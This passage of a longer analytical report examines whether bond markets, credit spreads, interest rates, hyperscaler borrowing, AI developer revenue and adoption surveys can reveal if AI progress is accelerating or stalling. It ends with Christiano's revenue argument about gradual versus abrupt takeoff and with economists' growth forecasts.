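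By about 2030, either AI earns enough to pay for continued expansion or the growth of its inputs slows. Even if the five companies' spending held steady at $1.2 trillion a year, annual depreciation on their equipment would eventually reach the same amount. They would need that much extra revenue to cover it, before paying for electricity and wages. Alphabet and Microsoft together take in about $880 billion a year from all their products. Epoch AI replies that AI capable of raising productivity across the economy would be worth trillions, which could justify the investment.

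A different reply is that better algorithms can replace computing power. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Suppose that capability rises by a fixed amount each time effective computing power (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) doubles. Effective computing power for training now grows by a factor of about 4.5 × 2.8 = 12.7 a year. If spending stopped growing and chips improved by 35% a year for the same money, that factor would fall to 1.35 × 2.8 = 3.8. The number of doublings per year would drop from 3.7 to 1.9. Progress would then slow to about half its current pace rather than stall, with gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index falling from 14 points a year to about 7.

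This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more computing power. Epoch AI doubts it, because researchers need large experiments to find better methods, and many of the most useful methods are ways to use more computing power. Its main example is reasoning models. Many researchers had expected such a method, but it worked only once models were large enough. If algorithmic gains also fell by half, progress would slow to about a third of its current pace. How much algorithmic progress depends on computing power is a key uncertainty, according to Epoch AI, and AI systems that do research could change the answer.

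These limits lie at or beyond the end of a three-year horizon. A slowdown in 2027 would need another cause, since most of the chips for that year's models are already on order or in place. Even if capex levelled off in 2028, as ICICI Bank projects, developers could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by moving chips from other uses to training.

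## Debt issuance, credit spreads and interest rates

Until 2025, the hyperscalers used their own cash to pay for nearly everything they built. In November 2025, UBS estimated that cash flow covered 80–90% of their planned capital expenditure, CNA reported. By July 2026, Goldman Sachs expected debt to equal about a third of that year's capital expenditure, according to CNA's *Hyperscaler debt binge pushes yields up as investor demand cools* (2026). The companies are borrowing more mainly because their capital expenditure has caught up with their operating cash flow. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have very high credit ratings, and Quartz (2026) describes their borrowing as a financing choice. It describes borrowing as a necessity for the fifth company, Oracle, which is two downgrades from junk status.

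The volume of borrowing is a poor indicator of AI progress. It grows when lenders are confident, but also when a company's cash flow falls short of its plans. Goldman Sachs put the hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure at about $750 billion and their operating cash flow at about $778 billion. If a stall reduced both by 10%, they would spend $75 billion less but also take in about $78 billion less, so they would have to borrow about as much as before.

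### How much the companies have borrowed

The five hyperscalers sold less than $50 billion of bonds a year up to 2024, about $108 billion in 2025 and about $277 billion in 2026 up to 11 November, according to a count Fitch Ratings published on 18 November 2026. The German site AktienCheck reports the count in *KI-Anleihen* (2026), citing a summary by TechNode. Forecasters had expected less. In March, Bank of America raised its forecast for 2026 from $140 billion to $175 billion, according to CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026). In July, Goldman Sachs expected about $250 billion.

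Other counts differ because they cover different things. Bank of America's total for 2025 includes a $27 billion private financing deal between Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl. S&P Global's narrower count covers direct issuance, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). Morgan Stanley counts AI companies' debt worldwide, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). A second AktienCheck article, also titled *KI-Anleihen* (2026), gives the figures from JPMorgan and the data company LSEG.

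| Who counted | What the count covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch | Bonds of the five hyperscalers in the US | about $108 billion | about $277 billion to 11 November |
| LSEG | Bonds of four hyperscalers in 2025, five in 2026 | about $108 billion | over $370 billion to 4 November |
| Bank of America | The five, with the Blue Owl deal | $121 billion | |
| S&P Global | Direct issuance by US hyperscalers | $70 billion | $115 billion in the first quarter |
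| JPMorgan | Highly rated AI debt worldwide, including loans for data centres and chips | | $368 billion for the year |
| Morgan Stanley | AI companies' debt worldwide | | $236 billion to 31 May, up to $570 billion forecast for the year |

Borrowing in foreign currencies probably explains much of the $93 billion gap between Fitch's and LSEG's figures for 2026. By June, the hyperscalers had raised the equivalent of $62 billion in euros, yen and other currencies, on top of $107 billion at home, according to CreditSights figures published in GlobalCapital.

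These bond counts leave out some of what the companies owe. If a partner borrows to build a data centre and a hyperscaler rents it, the hyperscaler has a long-term obligation but has sold no bonds. Leases and guarantees are becoming more important in financing AI infrastructure, according to S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). Mark Habib, the agency's head of digital infrastructure, warned in October that the companies may have more AI-related debt exposure than public information shows (EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible*, 2026).

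Forecasts of debt issuance for 2027 depend on how much of their spending companies finance with debt. Analysts' estimates of the five companies' capital expenditure add up to $1,129 billion. Fitch assumes that debt will cover 25% of it, which gives its figure of about $280 billion. Goldman Sachs assumes 35%, which would give $395 billion. The difference of $115 billion is larger than Fitch's total for 2025, and it comes from assumptions about financing rather than about how good the models are.

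### What Meta's lenders charge

The price of borrowing is more informative than the amount borrowed because it shows how much lenders charge for risk. The credit spread is the difference between the yield on a company's bond and the yield on a government bond of the same maturity. In early November 2026, Meta sold a bond due in 2056 at a spread of 2.2 percentage points over US Treasuries, about 0.9 points more than on a comparable Meta bond from April.

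Suppose 30-year Treasuries yielded 5% on both dates. Meta would then have paid 6.3% in April and 7.2% in November. An April bond bought at 100 would have to fall to about 89 by November to offer new buyers the same 7.2%. The additional 0.9 points would cost Meta $90 million a year for every $10 billion borrowed. That is small for a company that analysts expect to invest $212 billion in 2027, so the wider spread is more important as information than as an expense.

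A spread partly compensates lenders for possible default. If it did nothing else, the yearly probability of default would be roughly

default probability = spread / share of the money lost in a default.

Analysts often assume that bondholders lose 60% in a default. Meta's spread would then imply a default probability of 2.2% / 0.6 = 3.7% a year, or about a two-in-three chance of default over 30 years. Hardly any investor can believe that about a company rated AA−. Most of the spread must therefore compensate investors for other things, such as the risk of having to sell at a bad time or of holding too much debt from one company.

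### Weaker borrowers

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, depends far more on borrowing than Meta does. By late November 2026, its 9.625% bond due in 2032 had fallen to 74.9% of face value, which gives a yield of about 17%. ServerNews reported a yield of 15% earlier that month.

Lenders can also insure against a borrower's default by buying a credit default swap. Five years of this insurance on CoreWeave's debt cost a record 13.14% of the insured amount per year, compared with 3.56% for Oracle's. With the same assumption of a 60% loss, these prices imply five-year default probabilities of about 67% for CoreWeave and 26% for Oracle. Investors probably expect a lower chance of default than this, since sellers of the insurance also charge for taking on risk. But the gap between CoreWeave and Meta is too large to be explained only by how many bonds each has sold.

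A lender gets the same interest whether AI transforms the economy or earns the borrower just enough to repay the loan. Good news about AI can therefore raise the price of a company's bonds only slightly if the company would repay anyway. Bonds of borrowers close to default respond much more, because their repayment depends on customers continuing to rent computing capacity.

### Too many bonds or too little confidence

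The supply of new bonds explains a good part of the widening in spreads at the strongest companies. Orders for hyperscaler bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February 2026 to less than twice in July, according to the investment firm Apollo. Another firm, Sage Advisory, observed that spreads widened with each very large sale and then partly recovered. Amazon's $25 billion sale in July widened the spread on one of its existing 30-year bonds by about 0.2 points. Investors learn little about AI from a single sale, so this widening looks like an effect of supply. Fortune (2025) reported that Bank of America also attributed the first marked widening, in autumn 2025, to the "deluge of supply".

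Comparing hyperscalers with companies outside AI helps remove market-wide movements in spreads. Yuri Seliger of Bank of America found that spreads on ten-year hyperscaler bonds widened by about 0.5 points in 2026, while those of highly rated industrial companies without links to AI widened by about 0.2 points. The remaining 0.3 points are specific to the hyperscalers, but could come from the supply of bonds as well as investors' doubts.

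Spreads on long-term bonds are also ambiguous. The bond manager PIMCO (2026) found in May that the gap between ten-year and 30-year spreads at the hyperscalers was diverging from the gap at other non-financial companies. That would happen if investors doubted that AI would pay off over decades, or if they had too many long bonds to buy. Fitch found that 28% of the hyperscalers' debt sold in 2026 has a maturity of over 20 years, which fits the second explanation.

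CoreWeave's bonds are stronger evidence of doubt, because a 9.625% bond mostly attracts different investors from those who buy Microsoft's. But these investors may doubt things other than AI progress. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September, and higher rates hurt heavily indebted companies most. In October, an index of 50 AI-related shares fell by up to 10%. Mint's *Will Fed chair Kevin Warsh’s AI optimism put him in a corner* attributes the fall to fears that revenue growth would slow and that data centre companies would struggle to finance their expansion as interest rates rose.

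METR's November update still found rapid gains on tasks with checkable answers. The autumn's wider spreads were therefore not a response to a general stall already under way, although lenders might have been anticipating one. Treating them as a sign of stalled models would have been wrong, at least so far. Spreads are somewhat more likely to widen in a stall, but they could also widen if rapid progress led companies to sell twice as many bonds.

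### Why explosive growth should raise interest rates

Government bond yields might reveal beliefs about AI more directly, because they depend less on the fortunes of particular companies. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected advanced AI soon would push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, whether they expected the technology to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

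People generally prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders are scarce and the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to save. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. A simple version of the standard equation is

r = ρ + γg + p.

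Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, p is the yearly probability of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless, and γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. The table uses a ρ of 1% a year.

| Expectation | g | p | Real rate if γ = 1 | Real rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
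| Explosive growth | 10% | 0 | 11% | 21% |
| Ordinary growth with a risk of catastrophe | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% |

Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The equation assumes that everyone is certain about future growth, and uncertainty weakens the effect considerably. If γ = 1 and growth stays at 2% for ten years, then may rise to 10% for the next 20, the 30-year real rate is 3% when the boom is impossible and 8.3% when it is certain. With a 20% chance of a boom, the rate is only 3.6%, because a bond's price is an average over possible futures and its payments matter most to people in the futures where they have not become rich. If a year of impressive models raised the chance from 20% to 30%, the rate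 would rise by another third of a percentage point. Such a change can be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary news. After one Federal Reserve press conference in October 2026, the two-year Treasury yield fell by as much as 0.11 percentage points.

Even the direction of AI's effect on interest rates is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that faster growth need not raise rates, because growth can take different forms. In some economic models, growth comes from new kinds of goods, so the value of additional spending need not fall as people get richer.

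*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reaches the opposite result. In its model, each household's share of future AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, and interest rates rise substantially beforehand. But in Maresca's 2026 model, AI can raise growth and lower the safe interest rate if the gains go to shareholders while buyers of safe bonds lose income.

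### Thirty model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how bond yields respond to AI news. The July 2026 version uses 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It measures how Treasury yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and repeats this with 30 days on each side. The windows start early because some outsiders try models before the public does. Many windows overlap, so a regression divides each day's change in yields among the nearby releases.

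Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted for weeks. To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number per year as the actual release dates. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that a result this extreme would occur about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. A second test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the yields in time, gives 8%. With the longer windows, the two tests give 13% and 15%, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

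The researchers then sorted the releases by how the median forecast for the arrival of general AI changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress, and did not rise significantly around the others.

This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies for good news about AI. In the simplest model, each release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, assuming γ = 2. Alternatively, by the equation above, it would have lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the loss of expected growth adds up to 1.47 points. An investor who expected 2% growth in 2022 would have expected about 0.5% three years later, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi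 say that other explanations deserve attention.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" when the first version appeared. The 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility seriously, because yields respond to releases at all. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a reaction to news does not show what investors expect.

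Economists have proposed several reasons why good AI news might lower yields without lowering expected growth. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would make US government debt safer. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, they estimate that an additional 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would reduce Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced it in. If releases changed the safety of this debt, one would expect the cost of insuring it to change too, but Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic change around releases. Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and that they save much of the gain. PIMCO says that uncertainty about AI may also increase demand for safe assets.

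*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. Björkegren added models that anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed ones. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one, so the two roughly cancelled out. If beliefs about AI capability drove yields, open and closed releases of similar technology should move them in the same direction. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date for general AI closer and those that pushed it back. Andrews and Farboodi reply that their results are similar when they include Meta and DeepSeek, though Björkegren's sample has more open models.

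The results for corporate bonds are easier to interpret. Credit spreads for US companies with good ratings widened significantly around the 13 disappointing releases and narrowed slightly, but not significantly, around the other 17. Spreads may therefore contain some information about the pace of progress, though 13 events are few and the researchers tested many financial series.

### Competition for capital

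When Chow and colleagues first made their argument, the hyperscalers were borrowing too little for their bonds to have much effect on government yields. They now borrow more. In September 2026, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh listed AI investment among the reasons for higher long-term yields, along with a strong economy and political conflicts. He said the hyperscalers were raising funds and "the competition for capital is real", according to The Business Times' *Fed's Warsh lays out forces driving up bond yields* (2026).

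If Warsh is right, real interest rates can rise because companies are building data centres, even if nobody expects explosive growth. Yields could also stay high for some time after AI progress stalls, because construction can continue.

ICICI Bank calls the effect of AI borrowing on government debt "reverse crowding out", because government borrowing usually displaces private borrowing. According to NDTV Profit, the bank compares about $500 billion of AI debt in 2026 with the US Treasury's net issuance of $424 billion in 20- to 30-year bonds. This comparison exaggerates the pressure, because $500 billion is close to the bank's estimate for AI debt of all maturities, and the bank classes only 23% of hyperscaler bonds as very long-term. If other AI debt has the same mix, about $115 billion competes directly with the longest Treasuries, roughly a quarter of the Treasury's net issuance of those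 bonds.

PIMCO disputes that AI borrowing has raised Treasury yields much. A long-term yield consists of the short-term rates that investors expect and a term premium, which is the extra return for locking money up. A glut of bonds should raise the term premium. In a June article carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), PIMCO found that most of the rise in the ten-year yield since the start of the Iran conflict had come from expected short-term rates, and concluded that investors were mainly revising their forecasts of Federal Reserve policy. But the analysis predates much of the year's borrowing. By LSEG's count, four hyperscalers had sold $194 billion of bonds by 7 July, and all five had sold over $370 billion by early November.

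The same split could make the interest-rate test more useful. If investors expect explosive growth, they should also expect higher real short-term rates ten or more years ahead, while heavy borrowing should mainly raise the term premium. But economists can't observe the two parts of a yield separately and have to estimate them with a model. The estimates would have to be accurate to a few tenths of a percentage point to detect the change in beliefs that a year of AI news might cause.

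## Revenue, adoption and economic output

AI companies can repay their lenders only if customers pay for AI. Revenue also shows whether people find the models worth buying, which benchmarks don't measure. Until recently, outsiders knew the leading developers' revenue mainly from announcements and leaks. In November 2026, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on Nasdaq, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Going public required the company to publish its accounts.

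### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Developers usually announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A Reuters columnist, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue (quoted in Willison, 2026).

OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, as reported in Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Willison collected Anthropic's announcements up to May 2026. The two earliest Anthropic figures are less certain and come from *Meet the father of Claude*, by the investment firm InterCapital. The Anthropic figure for July 2025 comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

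| Date | OpenAI run rate | Basis | Anthropic run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | company | $0.09 billion (January 2024) | investment firm |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | company | $1 billion | investment firm |
| July 2025 | | | $4 billion | press |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | company | about $9 billion | company |
| April 2026 | | | over $30 billion | company |
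| May 2026 | | | over $47 billion | company |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | unnamed sources | $71 billion | stock-market filing |
| End of October 2026 | | | $81 billion | stock-market filing |

American rules require a company that goes public to file audited accounts for past years, though figures for part of a year are usually unaudited. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The run rate at the end of 2025 was about twice that year's revenue because sales grew so fast during the year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion annualised. This is close to the $71 billion run rate at the quarter's end, so in this case the accounts support the company's preferred measure.

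OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its recent revenue figures come from people who heard an investor call or saw documents. These sources put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* mentions a second report that gave an annual run rate of $70 billion instead of $50 billion. The $50 billion figure fits the quarter much better, because at $70 billion September alone would have brought in $5.8 billion, leaving only about $2.1 billion each for July and August.

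Adding the two companies' revenues together takes some care. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, explains that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the first method records $100 of revenue and the second records $80.

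Anthropic's profit figures can mislead for a different reason. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about three times its revenue. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), about $94.3 billion of this was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and the notes became a larger liability as the company's value rose. Most of the loss therefore reflects investors' growing confidence in the company.

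The growth rates of the two companies crossed during 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% in the next, a slowdown that Nolan (2026) leads with in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to almost 50%. Anyone tracking only one company would have seen either a sharp slowdown or a strong recovery, depending on the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi blames Anthropic's weaker quarter on models that customers liked less than OpenAI's, and expected Claude Opus 5.5 to reverse it. Such changes move customers between companies and are weak evidence about progress at the frontier.

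Combined revenue is the better series. Based on the figures above, it was about $10.4 billion in the first quarter, $18.2 billion in the second and $27 billion in the third, so its quarterly growth slowed from 75% to 48%. At the slower rate, revenue would still grow 4.8-fold in a year. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, equivalent to 48% a quarter, so its growth did not slow further.

### Sales during a standstill

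OpenAI's revenue grew fast both during the flat year after GPT-4's release, from March 2023 to February 2024, and afterward, so the flat year can't be identified from revenue. OpenAI had little revenue when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but its annualized revenue reached $2 billion by the end of 2023. It then roughly tripled in 2024, more than tripled in 2025, and grew at a similar yearly pace in the first nine months of 2026.

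Since the end of 2024, revenue and capability have risen together fairly consistently. The two companies' combined run rate was $7 billion when the top ECI score was 142.7, $29 billion at 155.1, and $121 billion at 167. In both intervals, revenue doubled for about every 6 points of ECI. This ratio is an unreliable way to infer ECI from revenue, because any two quantities that grow steadily will keep a steady ratio. It failed in 2023, when revenue soared while ECI barely rose, and it would probably fail again in the next stall, when an accurate estimate would matter most.

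Revenue can keep growing after AI progress stalls because customers have not yet used most of what existing models can do. An example with invented numbers shows how much revenue growth depends on this unused capability. Suppose capability freezes today, when revenue is $120 billion a year, and that each year revenue closes a quarter of the remaining gap to the level it would eventually reach with today's models.

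| Eventual revenue with today's models | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $120 billion | $240 billion | $330 billion | $398 billion |
| $3,000 billion | $120 billion | $840 billion | $1,380 billion | $1,785 billion |

If the third quarter's growth rate continued, revenue would reach about $580 billion in a year. A stall would leave revenue far below that trend with the smaller unused market, but above it in the first year with the larger one. The test therefore depends on the size of the unused market, which nobody knows. Growth falls every year in both rows (from 100% to 38% to 20% in the first), so a falling growth rate over several quarters is more informative than the level of revenue. A falling rate is still ambiguous, because growth also slows as companies get bigger.

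Price cuts make revenue harder to interpret as a sign of progress. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI cut its prices aggressively in 2026 while its sales recovered. The effect of a cut on revenue depends on how strongly customers respond. If the price halves and use rises by a factor of 2.8, revenue grows by 40%, but if use rises by a factor of only 1.4, revenue falls by 30%. Cheaper computing can therefore reduce revenue even though it is a real technical gain. Prices could also fall during a stall, because rivals would catch up with the leader and compete on cost.

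Revenue may also lag while capability climbs. Large customers take months to approve a new system, and a developer short of chips cannot serve everyone who wants to buy. Some of the strongest models are not on general sale. Observer reports that Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations.

### Suppliers who fund their customers

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a company that then buys the supplier's products. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales even though AI users have paid nothing. The sale is evidence that the chip maker believes in AI, which its investment had already shown.

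As part of Anthropic's listing, business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares privately. Anthropic in turn has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes at least $269 billion of this to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The same company can thus be Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and reseller. The $26 billion is almost three times what Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, so it could account for a good deal of these suppliers' future sales.

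Circular deals distort suppliers' revenue most. A developer's revenue comes from its customers, and the useful check is how much of its costs they cover. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million on revenue of nearly $17 billion, so customers covered about 97% of its operating costs. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion by its own adjusted measure, so customers covered about 48% of its costs and investors covered the rest. OpenAI may make some of its sales only because investors' money lets it charge less than the service costs.

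Revenue can also be circular when it comes from start-ups spending their investors' money on AI models, or from rival developers buying model outputs to train their own systems. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including other AI labs. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue over nine months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If a few of them are start-ups that depend on investment, a loss of investor confidence would quickly reduce Anthropic's sales.

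That would matter because Anthropic needs growth to meet its commitments. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, about as much as Anthropic's revenue run rate in September 2026. About half the total falls due by the end of 2030, which implies well over $100 billion a year after 2027. A year of flat revenue would leave little or nothing for salaries and other expenses, and would force Anthropic to raise more money or renegotiate. Circular deals therefore make good news look better but also spread the effects of bad news faster. They also link revenue, share prices and capital spending, so an observer who treats the three as separate confirmations of progress is partly counting the same money more than once.

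### Christiano's argument from revenue

Revenue also bears on the older dispute about whether AI will transform the world gradually or abruptly. In 2023 Paul Christiano argued that AI revenue was already evidence against an abrupt takeoff. On the gradual view, AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive, so revenue must pass every lower level first. On the abrupt view, explosive growth could start at almost any level of revenue, which Christiano put somewhere between $10 million a year, roughly what a team of ten might earn, and $10 trillion.

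He spread the abrupt view's probability evenly over the logarithm of revenue, so that each tenfold step is equally likely to contain the takeoff. There are six such steps between $10 million and $10 trillion. At $1 billion, two of the six have passed without a takeoff. The abrupt view gave that a probability of 4/6 and the gradual view gave it 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 in favour of the gradual view. At $100 billion, four steps have passed, the abrupt view's probability has dropped to 2/6, and the ratio is 3. In general,

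likelihood ratio = 6 / (13 − log₁₀ R),

where R is yearly revenue in dollars. Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed a combined run rate of $120 billion in September 2026, which gives a ratio of 3.1.

The size of the update depends on the range, and both ends are open to question. A critic pointed out that translation alone is an industry of about $60 billion a year, and that machines had done the cheap part of it since the 1990s. Hardly anyone would have predicted that AI could never earn $1 billion, so passing that mark should cause only a small update. Christiano granted that the upper end could be $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion.

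| Range for revenue just before an abrupt takeoff | Share ruled out at $121 billion | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief in the gradual view becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 68% | 3.1 | 76% |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 58% | 2.4 | 71% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 52% | 2.1 | 68% |
| $1 billion to $100 trillion | 42% | 1.7 | 63% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 0% | 1 | 50% |

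The third row also describes someone who accepted the whole argument in 2023 and has watched revenue since. For the wide ranges, the ratio stays between about 1.7 and 3.1, which is moderate evidence and holds under reasonable changes to the assumptions. Only someone who had placed the takeoff entirely above $1 trillion can ignore it.

The critic also rejected the procedure, arguing that a theory about how future AI will take off may imply nothing about today's software sales. By analogy, the law of conservation of energy can't be used to predict how fast tritium decays, but it would be absurd to treat it as a forecast spread evenly from a femtosecond to the age of the universe. Christiano replied that anyone who expects an abrupt takeoff must also believe that weaker systems will not transform the world first. That belief limits revenue, and it is fair to ask anyone who holds it what the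 limit is. His reply seems right, but it also allows the answer in the table's last row if there is a reason for it. The critic had one, expecting language models to level off as assistants to skilled people and a different kind of system to take off later.

This possibility shows how Christiano's question differs from the question of whether progress is rapid or stalled. Revenue of $120 billion is evidence that AI has large effects before any takeoff, whether or not models are still improving. If capability stalled tomorrow and revenue went on to reach $1 trillion, the ratio in the first row would rise to 6 even though frontier capability had not changed. The argument can also only move people away from expecting an abrupt takeoff. As Christiano admitted, no level of revenue could count in favour of one, and the only evidence for it would be the takeoff itself.

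He thought cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, since revenue depends on whether a transaction takes place within a firm or between two firms. Applying the formula to the roughly $730 billion of capital expenditure that four hyperscalers plan for 2026 would give a ratio of more than 5. But the companies are buying capacity before it is used, so the spending reflects expected effects rather than the actual effects the argument depends on.

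### Firms that use AI and what they get from it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then broadened the question to use in any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share rose to nearly 18%. A chart that joins the two series shows a jump at the end of 2025 caused by the change in wording. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

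If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by 4 percentage points every eight months, it will reach half in about four and a half years. If adoption follows an S-curve, it will take about three and a half. Both dates fall outside a short horizon. This share also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 a year later, but an increase of that size barely changes the share of American firms using AI.

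More use has so far produced much smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan summarised in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Bottlenecks could explain the first gap. If a person's coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job speeds up by

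1 / (1 − f + f/2.8),

where f is the share of the job that consists of writing code. The result is 1.3 when f is 36%. The study's numbers are thus what one would expect if coding made up about a third of the work of releasing software. The missing downloads have a different explanation, since people have only so much time for new apps.

AI adoption can rise without more firms reporting an effect on profit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are based on managers' own answers, and a firm's costs tend to come before its gains. Still, adoption alone is weak evidence of higher productivity.

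These figures fit both the fast and the slow view, since adoption is gradual under both. On the slow view, firms first have to reorganise work, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. On the fast view, the decisive feedback happens inside a few AI companies, which do not have to wait for insurers or hospitals to change their procedures. Neither view implies that the Census share will be 30% rather than 25% next year, so either figure would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

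The cause of a change in employment is also hard to establish. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it had little connection to whether employers had adopted AI.

### What economists expect for growth

If AI raises productivity on a large scale, the gains should eventually appear in economic output. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people how large the effect would be for a given level of capability. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants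 gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI could do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do in 2030 | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

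None of the survey's three scenarios describes a stall. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026, so AI may have matched the slow scenario's software example almost five years early on well-defined programming tasks. But the survey's standard is stricter, because AI must do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. In the rapid scenario, in which AI comes to outperform people at most tasks, economists forecast 3.3% for the first period and 3.5% for the second. AI specialists gave a similar forecast for the first period, 3.7%, but expected 5.3% in the second. Based on the economists' forecasts, an observer who has to decide in the next three years would need to detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points a year.

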